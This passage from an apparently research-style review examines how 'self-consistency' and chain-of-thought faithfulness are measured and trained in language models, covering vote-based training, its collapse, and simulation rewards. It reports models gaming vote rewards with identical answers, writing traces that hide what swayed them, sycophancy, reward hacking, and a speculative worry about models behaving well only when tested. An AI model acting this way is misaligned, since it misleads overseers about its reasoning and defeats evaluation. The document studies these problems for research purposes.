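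The method of extracting answers could have distorted the scores. Traces were limited to 1,024 tokens and direct answers to 50. If the program found no clearly marked answer, it took the last number in the text. When a response was cut off mid-calculation, that number was probably wrong, and the resulting mismatch counted as faithfulness. Such errors might also explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 78% with one sample, when the much smaller Gemma-2-9B reached 86.5% on GSM8K in Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). But the limits were the same for every number of samples, so they would explain the jump only if failures were more common in some runs than in others.

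Two other published figures also suggest an error. For Claude with one sample, the 95% interval runs from 0.23 to 0.31, but 100 scores of 0 or 1 with an average of 0.27 should give an interval of about 0.18 to 0.36. The stated total of 10,400 requests equals the number of traces (4 models × 100 problems × 26 traces), which leaves none for the direct answers. The paper doesn't give enough detail to identify the fault, but the jump more likely comes from the data or the code than from Claude's reasoning.

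Voting could still be related to faithfulness if traces that end in the winning answer are more faithful on average than those that end in a losing one. Testing this would require scoring the two groups separately, with a measure of faithfulness that does not depend on how easy the problem is.

### Wrong traces before right answers

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, use "unfaithful" differently again. They call a trace unfaithful if it is wrong and the answer is right, or the reverse. This definition can disagree with Mehta's score in both directions, as the babysitting problem shows:

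| Direct answer | Steps in the trace | Answer after the trace | Mehta | Li, Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Right | 10 | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| 12 | Right | 10 | Faithful | Faithful |
| 10 | Wrong | 12 | Faithful | Faithful |
| 10 | Wrong | 10 | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| 12 | Wrong | 10 | Faithful | Unfaithful |

Li, Cao and colleagues checked by hand 50 traces from each of six datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, a wrong trace came before a right answer in 17 of 50 cases on ProntoQA and 7 of 50 on ProofWriter, both of which test logical deduction, but in only 1 of 50 on GSM8K. A right trace came before a wrong answer once in all 300 cases. In one example, the trace left out a fact that was given in the question and needed for the right answer, that Gary is quiet. An analysis of which parts of the input influenced the answer suggested that the model had taken such missing facts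 directly from the question.

Such a mismatch, like a miracle step, suggests that something other than the written steps contributed to the answer, unless the error was harmless or a second error cancelled it. A match is weaker evidence, since even a sound trace can be unfaithful.

By this standard, voting does seem to help. Li, Cao and colleagues also measured each trace's similarity to a reference solution, counting high similarity as faithful when the answer was right and low similarity as faithful when it was wrong. On ProntoQA, voting raised the average faithfulness score from 78.0 to 83.6, but it also raised accuracy from 86.8% to 93.2%. If right and wrong answers had equally similar traces, the gain in accuracy alone would add more than four points to the score.

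Correctness also affects human judgements of faithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports that 69% of the traces people labelled unfaithful in *FaithCoT-Bench* ended in wrong answers. Whether an answer was wrong predicted the labels (AUROC 0.696) at least as well as any purpose-built metric tested, though a language model judge did better (0.782). Measures based on whether the answer changes tend to make accurate models look less faithful, whereas these labels link unfaithfulness with mistakes.

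### When a model needs its trace

Newer experiments support the 2023 finding that traces matter more on harder tasks. Jia and Mu took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved, altered one step and had the model continue from there. The model then got the answer wrong in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The kind of alteration differed between benchmarks, so they also ran matched comparisons. Misleading statements of the kind used on the other benchmarks caused errors in 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, while changed numbers caused errors in 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task.

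These experiments also expose a weakness in the added-mistake test. A model may continue with "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" and recover the right answer, so the answer stays the same even though the model has clearly responded to the altered step. Jia and Mu therefore separate such corrections from cases where the model ignores the error without comment, although the classification depended heavily on how they instructed the judge.

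In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B partway through their traces and made them answer immediately. On MMLU, the forced answers often matched the final ones from the beginning, well before a model reading the trace could predict the final answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the forced answers started much closer to chance and improved as the trace went on. Stopping the trace once a probe of the model's activations predicted the answer with high confidence saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU but only 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

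Other researchers have measured how much text follows the point at which the answer settles:

- Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, found that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed during the trace on only 32% of queries. The model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change.
- *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens in five models came after the model first reached its final answer.
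- Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often move to a stable answer in a single step. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

The later steps may still be useful. A check that leaves a correct answer unchanged might have caught a mistake on another problem.

In some cases the answer is largely settled before the trace begins. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that probes could predict the final answers of instruction-tuned models from activations just before the first step, with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. But *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) argues mathematically that on "maximally serial" tasks, roughly those whose steps must be done one after another, accuracy depends entirely on what the trace contains.

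A trace may describe the model's calculation fairly well even if the model did not need it. When DeepSeek V3 solved systems of equations with no trace or filler, Brauer and colleagues could read the intermediate values from its activations, and earlier steps of the solution appeared in earlier layers. A written solution listing those values would not change the answer, so it would score as unfaithful under Mehta's measure even though the model had calculated the same values internally.

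## Training models to agree with themselves

Researchers also train models to be consistent. Pres and colleagues have proposed a single objective that covers every sense of the word, but existing methods usually target one sense at a time. Some reward a model for giving the answer that most of its other samples give, and others reward explanations that match its behaviour.

### Rewarding the majority answer

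Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 3 8B on questions without using an answer key. The model samples k responses to each question. Training then makes a response with the most common final answer more likely, relative to one with the least common answer. Each pair of responses has the weight

w = (V⁺ − V⁻)/k

where V⁺ and V⁻ are the votes for the two answers, so lopsided votes count for more. If the model answers "yes" eight times out of ten when asked whether the train journey takes more than 150 minutes, the pair favours "yes" with a weight of 0.6. If it wrongly answers "yes" seven times out of ten to the opposite question, that pair favours "yes" too, with a weight of 0.4.

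Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used votes as a reward for reinforcement learning in *TTRL*, short for "test-time reinforcement learning". The model trains on the test questions themselves, but without their answers. It samples 64 responses to a question, and the reward for a response with final answer aᵢ is

R(aᵢ) = 1 if aᵢ = â, and 0 otherwise

where â is the most common answer. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the question. On the first train question the average is 0.8, so a "yes" scores +0.2 and a "no" scores −0.8, and the update makes "yes" more likely. On the opposite question a "yes" scores +0.3 and a "no" −0.7, so the update makes the wrong answer more likely.

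He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculated how far one round of this can go. Write p for the current probability of the majority answer and β for the strength of a penalty on moving away from the current model. If the majority answer stays fixed, its probability can rise to

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

A real update goes only part of the way. With β = 1, the limit for "yes" is 92% on the first train question, up from 80%, and 86% on the second, up from 70%. After three full rounds, the figures would be 99% and 98%. The votes would then agree almost perfectly on both questions, but the share of contradictory answer pairs would have risen from 62% to 97%.

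By the same calculation, all traces that end in the majority answer gain probability by the same factor, so their relative proportions do not change. If a quarter of the traces that reach "yes" contain an arithmetic error, a quarter still will after training. Prasad and colleagues' method does not favour sound traces either, since it picks at random among the responses that share the winning answer.

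### Gains without an answer key

Both methods raised accuracy considerably on most benchmarks:

| Method | Model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference optimisation | Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 41.2% | 63.9% |
| Preference optimisation | Llama 3 8B | MATH | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| Preference optimisation | Llama 3 8B Instruct | ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 11.6% | 18.1% |
| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
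| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA-Diamond | 29.1% | 27.7% |

A similar method that used the answer key did only slightly better than preference optimisation, with 64.3% on GSM8K and 20.3% on MATH.

Some of TTRL's gain probably comes from learning to finish an answer in the expected form. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% on those of medium difficulty, which is hard to explain by mathematical ability. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072, and training cut the average to 624.

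Training also gives single answers some of the benefit of voting. In Prasad and colleagues' second round of training on GSM8K, greedy accuracy rose from 61.0% to 63.9%, while the accuracy of an eight-sample vote fell from 71.5% to 71.1%. But Zuo and colleagues found that after TTRL, single samples were more accurate on average than the untrained model's majority vote.

They attribute part of this to a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Suppose the correct answer is 7, and ten samples give 3 twice, 7 once and seven other numbers once each. The majority answer is 3, which is wrong, but the seven other wrong answers correctly get a reward of 0, so 70% of the rewards are right. Even so, the update for that question makes only the wrong answer 3 more likely, and it makes 7 less likely along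 with the rest.

### Collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, compared training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same reward to training it with an answer key. The two methods did about equally well at first. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, the vote-trained model's performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while its reward suddenly jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost any question, which earns the maximum reward because all the samples agree.

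Later studies found the same rise and fall. He et al. varied the settings for five rewards that use only a model's own outputs, including majority votes, and nearly all runs eventually deteriorated. Even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 steps. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such methods, describes a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, and another in which the accuracy of the model's samples fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

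Average accuracy can rise even as a model gets worse at individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem during TTRL. Llama 3.2 3B's average on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, but they classed 53.8% of the problems as degraded and only 0.2% as newly learned. Most of the gain came from problems the model could already solve some of the time. Once a wrong answer had won the vote for a while, the right one rarely came back. Only 0.8% of problems degraded for the stronger Qwen3-4B, because its majority answers were mostly right to begin with.

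The remedies that work best bring in information from outside the model. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, at a point chosen with a small set of labelled questions. According to *Checking the Checkers*, one group prevented collapse by obtaining labels for a targeted 20% of problems, though labelling a random 20% did not help. Another used the proof checker Lean to test the majority answer and matched the results of training on an answer key. Stabilising the vote alone delays collapse but cannot correct an answer the model consistently gets wrong.

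### Why wrong votes often do little harm

The calculation by He and colleagues treats each question separately, but all questions share one set of weights. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that these shared weights explain why training on wrong labels works as well as it does. In the models they measured, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions in the batch accounted for the rest.

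Wrong labels therefore matter mainly if they push the model in a common direction. The sum of B updates grows roughly as √B when they point in unrelated directions, but in proportion to B when they share a direction. For a batch of 256 questions, the sum is about 16 times the size of a single update in the first case and 256 times in the second. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from majority votes were about as unrelated to one another as those from a random reward. For all five models, the average update from votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from correct labels, within the margin of error.

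They tested the explanation by corrupting correct labels in two ways. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random did not change the direction of the average update. But when they flipped the same share systematically, penalising the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones, the average update's cosine similarity with the correct update fell to 0.29. With 31% flipped this way, the similarity was −0.13, meaning the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

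This evidence covers the early part of training. The runs lasted about 20 steps, while other researchers saw collapse only after hundreds, and errors were already accumulating slightly faster than chance would produce. Training on correct labels also improved accuracy more than training on vote rewards. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote rewards and to 84.5% with correct labels.

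Wilson and colleagues expect vote rewards to fail when a model makes the same error on many questions, as with common misconceptions. One such error would be a tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question, like the one Arcuschin and colleagues suspected. Vote training on a set of yes-or-no comparisons would probably strengthen this tendency. Because each question has its own vote, the reward would not reflect contradictions between answers to different questions.

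Sharing weights does not create an incentive for sound traces either. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that some models quickly reached nearly the highest reward in training but did poorly on new problems. Their traces often did not support their correct answers. Rahman and colleagues call the missing property "reasoning faithfulness", meaning that the steps logically support the answer. A trace can have this property even if it played no part in producing the answer.

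### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

A reward can also depend on the explanation. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes training a model to prefer explanations that draw on the same parts of the input as its decision, much as CC-SHAP would score them. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead reward a trace if it helps a second model, the simulator, to predict what the first model will do. With cues, the method works like this:

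1. Add a cue, such as a professor's opinion, to a question with two options. The question without the cue serves as the counterfactual input.
2. Have the model answer both versions.
3. Show the simulator the version with the cue, together with the model's trace and answer, and have it predict the model's answer without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite the trace to state the cue's influence. Allow up to ten attempts to produce a trace from which the simulator predicts correctly.
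5. Train the model to make the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely, then repeat the process with the new model.

Write x, r and y for the original input, trace and answer, x′ and y′ for the counterfactual input and the model's answer to it, and g for the simulator's prediction. The score of a trace is

F_trace = 1[g(x, r, y, x′) = y′]

and the baseline, for which the simulator sees the answer but not the trace, is

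F_answer = 1[g(x, y, x′) = y′]

The trace helped the simulator if F_trace − F_answer is 1 and misled it if the difference is −1. Hase and Potts give such cases five times the normal weight in training.

In one of their test questions, a woman says she ate the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and asks whether this was morally unacceptable. She adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered "no" and called the act minor, without giving her opinion as a reason. After training, it argued that the act was unacceptable, wrote that it would adjust its response to fit her view, and answered "no" again. The simulator could then tell that the model would say "yes" without her opinion in the question. The model still gives way to the user, but Hase and Potts want the trace to show whether a cue mattered, not to stop the model from using it.

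### Results on cues and on other questions

Hase and Potts score cues by the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator detects a cue's influence when there is one, and how often it correctly finds none. If cues change 35% of answers, a simulator that never reports influence is right 65% of the time, but its geometric mean is 0. The "35 accuracy points" in their abstract are points on this measure. gpt-oss-120b gained about 35 points on MMLU and 31 to 48 on four other datasets. On the entailment task, detection rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

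The score of the simulator that saw only answers barely changed, so the gains came from the traces. The gains also extended to cues and subjects not used in training. After training on MMLU with cues, the smaller gpt-oss-20b improved from 0.25 to 0.72 on medical exam questions. Telling a model how the test works helped much less than training. Qwen3-235B gained 11 points from being told and 36 from training.

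The gains were much smaller on generic counterfactuals, for which a language model wrote a related question, for instance by replacing "most" with "least". Hase and Potts kept only pairs on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator would need the trace. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On the entailment task, the trace's contribution over the baseline grew only from 1.5 to 2.4 points. On two of the other datasets, the improvement came from changes in the model's answers, and on MMLU there was no improvement.

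Training also helped little with cues that argue against an answer, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect. It raised Qwen3-235B's score from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. Hase and Potts had trained the model on these same opposing cues, and it learned the training questions perfectly, so a lack of transfer from one kind of cue to the other does not fully explain the small gain.

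In a further experiment, the cue appeared in the counterfactual input, so the model had to describe how it would respond to a cue it had not yet seen. The trained model guessed which cue to discuss, and its descriptions often didn't help the simulator. This may also explain the small gains on generic counterfactuals, since a model can't easily anticipate which feature of a question someone will change.

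### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

A model can satisfy a simulation reward by changing its traces, its answers or both. In the train example, the user's opinion that the journey takes under two and a half hours changes the model's answer from "yes" to "no". Suppose the simulator relies entirely on the trace:

| Answer with the opinion | Answer without it | Trace written with the opinion | Prediction |
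|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | It takes 145 minutes, so no | Wrong |
| No | Yes | It takes 155 minutes, but I will go with the user's view | Right |
| Yes | Yes | It takes 155 minutes, so yes | Right |
| No | No | It takes 145 minutes, so no | Right |

The top row describes the model before training. The model could earn the reward by acknowledging the opinion, ignoring it, or making the same arithmetic mistake in both cases. To discourage shifts such as repeating the mistake, Hase and Potts also train the model on many of its own answers to the questions without cues.

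The weighting can also make the model more likely to follow cues. A trace can help the simulator only where the answer alone would have misled it, which happens mostly when a cue has changed the model's answer. Giving these cases extra weight therefore teaches the model to follow the cue as well as report it. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models, while higher weights could increase it.

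### Does a higher score mean a more faithful trace?

Hase and Potts argue that the training makes a model's reasoning traces much more informative, at least about whether a cue, meaning a suggestion in the prompt, swayed the model. The trained model could not have reached its scores by blaming a cue every time, because that would have raised its rate of false alarms. It also did well on new cues, so it could not have simply memorised the ones used in training.

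However, a measure becomes less useful as a test once models are trained on it. Before training, a trace that mentions a cue is some evidence that the model represents the cue's influence and reports it, but a model trained on rewritten traces may have learned only to add a certain sentence after a professor's opinion. Testing with new cues only partly guards against this, because those cues also favour one option. The weak results on opposing cues and generic questions suggest that the model learned to report a familiar kind of influence rather than its reasons in general. Success on a different test of faithfulness would be better evidence, though Sun and colleagues found that gains on one metric do not always carry over to others.

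Training might also make such a sentence true. The trace comes before the answer, so writing that it will defer to the user may lead the model to do so. Researchers could check this by deleting the sentence from the trace and having the model continue. If the answer changed to "yes" in the doughnut case, the sentence would be part of what produces the "no", even if the untrained model had reached the same answer in another way. If the answer stayed the same, the sentence could still correctly report that the user's opinion mattered, but the model would not have needed to write it to reach that answer.

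## A proposal to treat every sense as one property

Pres and colleagues propose their single objective in a position paper, *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, which appeared in March 2026 and was revised in August. They argue that training usually scores each response separately and so misses conflicts between responses. In their opening example, a model agrees with one user who suggests the flavouring MSG is safe and with another who suggests it is harmful.

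### One function for many rules

Let x₁ to xₙ be a set of prompts and y₁ to yₙ the model's outputs. Pres and colleagues define a consistency function φ(x₁, ..., xₙ, y₁, ..., yₙ), which is higher when the outputs fit together better, and they want training to raise its average. For many properties they build φ from a rule: if the prompts stand in relation R, the outputs must stand in relation S. In symbols,

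φ = 1[R(x₁, ..., xₙ) → S(y₁, ..., yₙ)] − 1

The bracket is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if the outputs break it, so φ is 0 for a consistent set and −1 for an inconsistent one. For paraphrases, R is "the prompts mean the same" and S is "the outputs mean the same".

The average should cover only prompts that stand in relation R, because all others satisfy the rule automatically. For the same reason, Li and colleagues counted only the cases to which a rule applied.

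The format is older than the position paper. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) pairs relations between questions with conditions on the probabilities a model gives. If one event implies another, the model must not give the first a higher probability than the second. A forecaster that gives a 70% chance of rain on Saturday and a 60% chance of rain at the weekend breaks this rule. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used such rules where people could not easily check a model's answers. In one test, an AI judge denied a defendant bail, then granted it after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

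Pres and colleagues divide their rules into two levels. At the *instance level*, the rule connects ordinary answers, none of which is about the others. At the *meta level*, one output describes how the model behaves elsewhere, such as "I would refuse this request but not that one" or "My accuracy on maths questions is about 70%". φ then compares this description with the behaviour.

A rule written in this notation can still be wrong. For factual consistency, Pres and colleagues let R be "x₁ contradicts x₂" and S be "y₁ contradicts y₂", where the outputs are verdicts of true or false. This works in their example, in which the model has just learned that the first statement is true. But "The journey takes 140 minutes" and "The journey takes 160 minutes" contradict each other, and both are false if the journey takes 155 minutes. A model that correctly rejected both would break the rule. Either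 R should cover only a statement and its negation, or S should require only that the model does not accept both.

### The train journey in this notation

Each property in the train example needs its own R and S. The last column gives the average φ over random pairs of samples.

| Property | R: the prompts | S: the outputs | Average φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote agreement | Are identical | Give the same final answer | −0.32 |
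| Related-query consistency | Ask opposite questions | Are one "yes" and one "no" | −0.62 |
| Related-query consistency | Differ only in the user's opinion | Give the same final answer | −0.74 |
| Explanation-behaviour consistency | Differ only in the user's opinion | Include a second answer that fits the first trace | −0.74 |

In the first row, the model answers "yes" 80% of the time, so two samples match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which gives −0.32. The match probability is a different quantity from the vote agreement, which is 0.8. If the most common answer has a share of 0.5, two samples match 50% of the time when there is one other answer, but 37.5% of the time when two other answers split the remainder equally.

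The last two rows have the same R and the same score, but they measure different things. The traces give only the times as reasons, which implies that the answer would be the same without the user's opinion. They fail the fourth row's test whenever removing the opinion changes the answer. Suppose the nine traces that end in "no" had given the correct duration and stated that the model would follow the user. The answers would still conflict, so the third row would stay at −0.74. But the traces would imply that the model would answer "yes" without the opinion. It does so 80% of the time, so the fourth row would rise to −0.20.

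Pres and colleagues barely discuss agreement among repeated samples, the sense of "self-consistency" that became established in 2022. Repeated sampling fits their notation easily, but they do not work through it. Their examples of related inputs are paraphrases, counterfactuals, versions from different times and different framings of a request. The revision adds Prasad and colleagues, who trained on agreement among repeated samples, to its list of work the framework can cover, under the label "reasoning inconsistency". The paper mentions Wang and colleagues' voting method only in an appendix, as a case where a program can check consistency.

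Their proposed check on reasoning traces can also miss a factor that changed the model's answer if the trace does not name it. They suggest altering the factors that a trace names as decisive, then checking whether the model behaves as the trace implies. They connect this with the cue test of Chen, Benton and colleagues, but in that test the researchers choose the factor. The traces in the train example name only the times. A researcher following the suggestion would change the arrival time and leave the user's opinion in the prompt, so the model could pass even though the opinion had changed its answer.

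### Changing the description or the behaviour

When a model's description of itself does not match its behaviour, training can change either one. Suppose the model in the train example also tells a user who asks about its habits, "I work from the timetable and ignore what users expect." Training with a *self-description* objective changes the description, perhaps to "I often go along with a user's estimate," and leaves the behaviour alone. Training with a *self-alignment* objective keeps the description and teaches the model to ignore the estimate. Either change raises φ from −1 to 0, so the score can't be used to tell which one was made.

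Only self-description aims for a more accurate account of what the model already does. Self-alignment may well be more useful, since a user would rather have the right answer than an honest account of a wrong one. But it makes the description true by changing the model's behavior, and it needs a good description to start from. A model that described itself as always deferring to users would learn to defer more. Counterfactual Simulation Training mostly trains for self-description, which is why Hase and Potts took steps to keep the model's answers from shifting.

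In one of the paper's examples of self-alignment, a model grades its own summaries and is trained to make highly graded ones more likely. This rewards high grades but does nothing to make the grades accurate. A model that writes a poor summary and grades it as poor has described itself correctly, but the objective gives it little reward.

Pres and colleagues conjecture that work in each direction will help the other, because well-behaved models should be easier to explain and explainable models easier to control. They also cite findings that models often report good traits on questionnaires and then behave differently, so a model's description of itself is not always a sound basis for either kind of training.

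### The case for a common framework

The practical attraction is that researchers could use the same tools for every rule. One option is to choose the model's weights, θ, to maximise

L(θ) + λE[φ]

where L is an ordinary training objective, such as imitating good answers, E[φ] is the average consistency and λ sets how much consistency counts. Another is to sample outputs, discard the inconsistent ones and train on the rest. Researchers could also generate related prompts automatically, for instance by swapping the gendered words in a question, and have a language model judge the outputs. A new property would then require a new R and S but no new method.

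Pres and colleagues also hope that training models on some rules will make them follow others, much as training on some instructions teaches them to follow new ones. They report no experiment on this, though Hase and Potts found some transfer to new cues.

### Objections

The framework could move the difficulty from training a good model to writing a good φ. Pres and colleagues reply that recognising a conflict between two responses is much easier than producing consistent responses, and that language models can do the judging. This is plausible for "yes" and "no" answers but less so for explanations. Young's two methods of judging, for example, often disagreed about the same traces. Pres and colleagues also suggest that the judge could share its weights with the model under test, which would make shared mistakes more likely.

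Pres and colleagues warn of degenerate solutions, in which a model avoids contradiction by being evasive. A model that answers "I can't tell" to everything satisfies any rule that requires matching answers. On opposite questions, it passes if S forbids only contradictions but fails if S requires one "yes" and one "no". Similarly, the collapsed models in the vote-training experiments gave the same answer to almost any question. The revision adds an explicit statement that training should combine consistency with an ordinary objective to prevent trivial solutions.

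Requiring consistency can also make a model less flexible. An appendix to the paper discusses models that adapt to the values of different groups of users. One rule requires different answers when two groups' values conflict on a question, whereas the rule against flattery requires the same answer whatever the user prefers. Both rules can be right, because a user's beliefs about animals should affect a dinner suggestion but not a train's arrival time. Whoever writes R must first decide which features of a prompt are relevant, and the notation does not help with that decision.

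Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, fits the framework least well. If a model gives probability q of being right and then answers N times, its score is

φ = score(q, (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ)

where aᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the scoring rule favours honest probabilities. On the opposite train question, the model answers "yes" seven times out of ten, but the correct answer is "no". A stated confidence of 70% would match its vote agreement exactly, yet its accuracy is 30%. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that the aᵢ must come from an outside source of truth. Calibration is therefore a relation between the model and the world, and calling it self-consistency stretches the word further.

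The revision also cites evidence that consistency training can make a model worse. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven consistency methods. The methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) in 63% of runs, but reduced sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with users) in only 25%. One method trains a model so that its internal activations on a prompt with a biasing cue match those on the same prompt without the cue. On average, it lowered the reward hacking rate by 55 percentage points but raised the sycophancy rate by 19.

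Africa and Mani suggest that agreeing with the user is a stable habit, while reward hacking takes many forms and breaks down more easily. Their sycophantic models also had that fault before consistency training began, so the outputs used as targets were often sycophantic. Across methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base Llama models but hardly changed in the versions Meta had trained to follow instructions. Training models on their own greedy answers, with no consistency step, reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs, so consistency may not explain all of the benefit.

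Pres and colleagues raise a more speculative worry that a model pushed to be consistent everywhere might develop a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise tests and behave well only during them. They respond that a model trained to describe itself faithfully might report an intention to deceive. That depends on the training having produced true descriptions, but a model that behaves well whenever someone is checking would also score well on φ.

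### Other ways of sorting consistency

Novikova and colleagues sort the existing definitions instead of merging them. *Formal* kinds of consistency follow rules of logic, such as negation, symmetry and transitivity. *Informal* kinds include keeping the same moral values across situations and agreeing with a source document. This division concerns what S requires, so it does not separate the three senses. Their distinction between varying the input and drawing several outputs from the same input separates them better. They also see some value in inconsistency, which can make a model more creative and prompt users to check what it writes.

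Even the names of the subtypes are ambiguous. In the survey by Novikova and colleagues, "factual consistency" often means that a summary does not contradict the document it summarises. Pres and colleagues use the term to mean that a model's answers to different questions fit together, including after the model learns something new. A summariser could meet the first definition but not the second if each summary is faithful to its document but the summaries contradict each other.

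Africa and Mani use another general formula, which training tries to make small:

E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))]

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting or sampling the same input x, f is some function of the model's outputs or internal states, and d is a distance. Unlike the position paper, the proposal explicitly includes differences in sampling. But its formula rewards similarity, so it can handle opposite questions only if f first reverses one of the answers. According to the proposal, the choice of τ, f and d determines what kind of agreement the training enforces.

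Mancoridis and Hitzig group their tests by task. In one group, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" becomes correct, then answers its own version. Other groups test whether the model can judge its own rationales and its own examples of a concept. The second prompt in these tests contains the model's first output, so researchers cannot write both prompts in advance, as they can with a pair of paraphrases. Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that, across models, the more consistent ones repeat more clinical mistakes, but within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept.

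### Does one definition remove the ambiguity?

The general definition shows what the senses have in common, but "self-consistent" has no definite meaning until someone specifies R and S. A high score is also not always desirable. In one proposal by Pres and colleagues, a model writes a prompt intended to make itself break a rule, and then receives that prompt. φ is 0 if the model breaks the rule and −1 if it does not, so the safest model would get the lowest score.

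The notation is most useful when authors are required to fill it in, because they then have to state which prompts they compared and what they expected of the outputs. For a meta-level rule, they should also state whether training changed the description or the behaviour. They could then often drop the term "self-consistency" and report, for example, that the model gave opposite answers to opposite questions in 38% of sample pairs.
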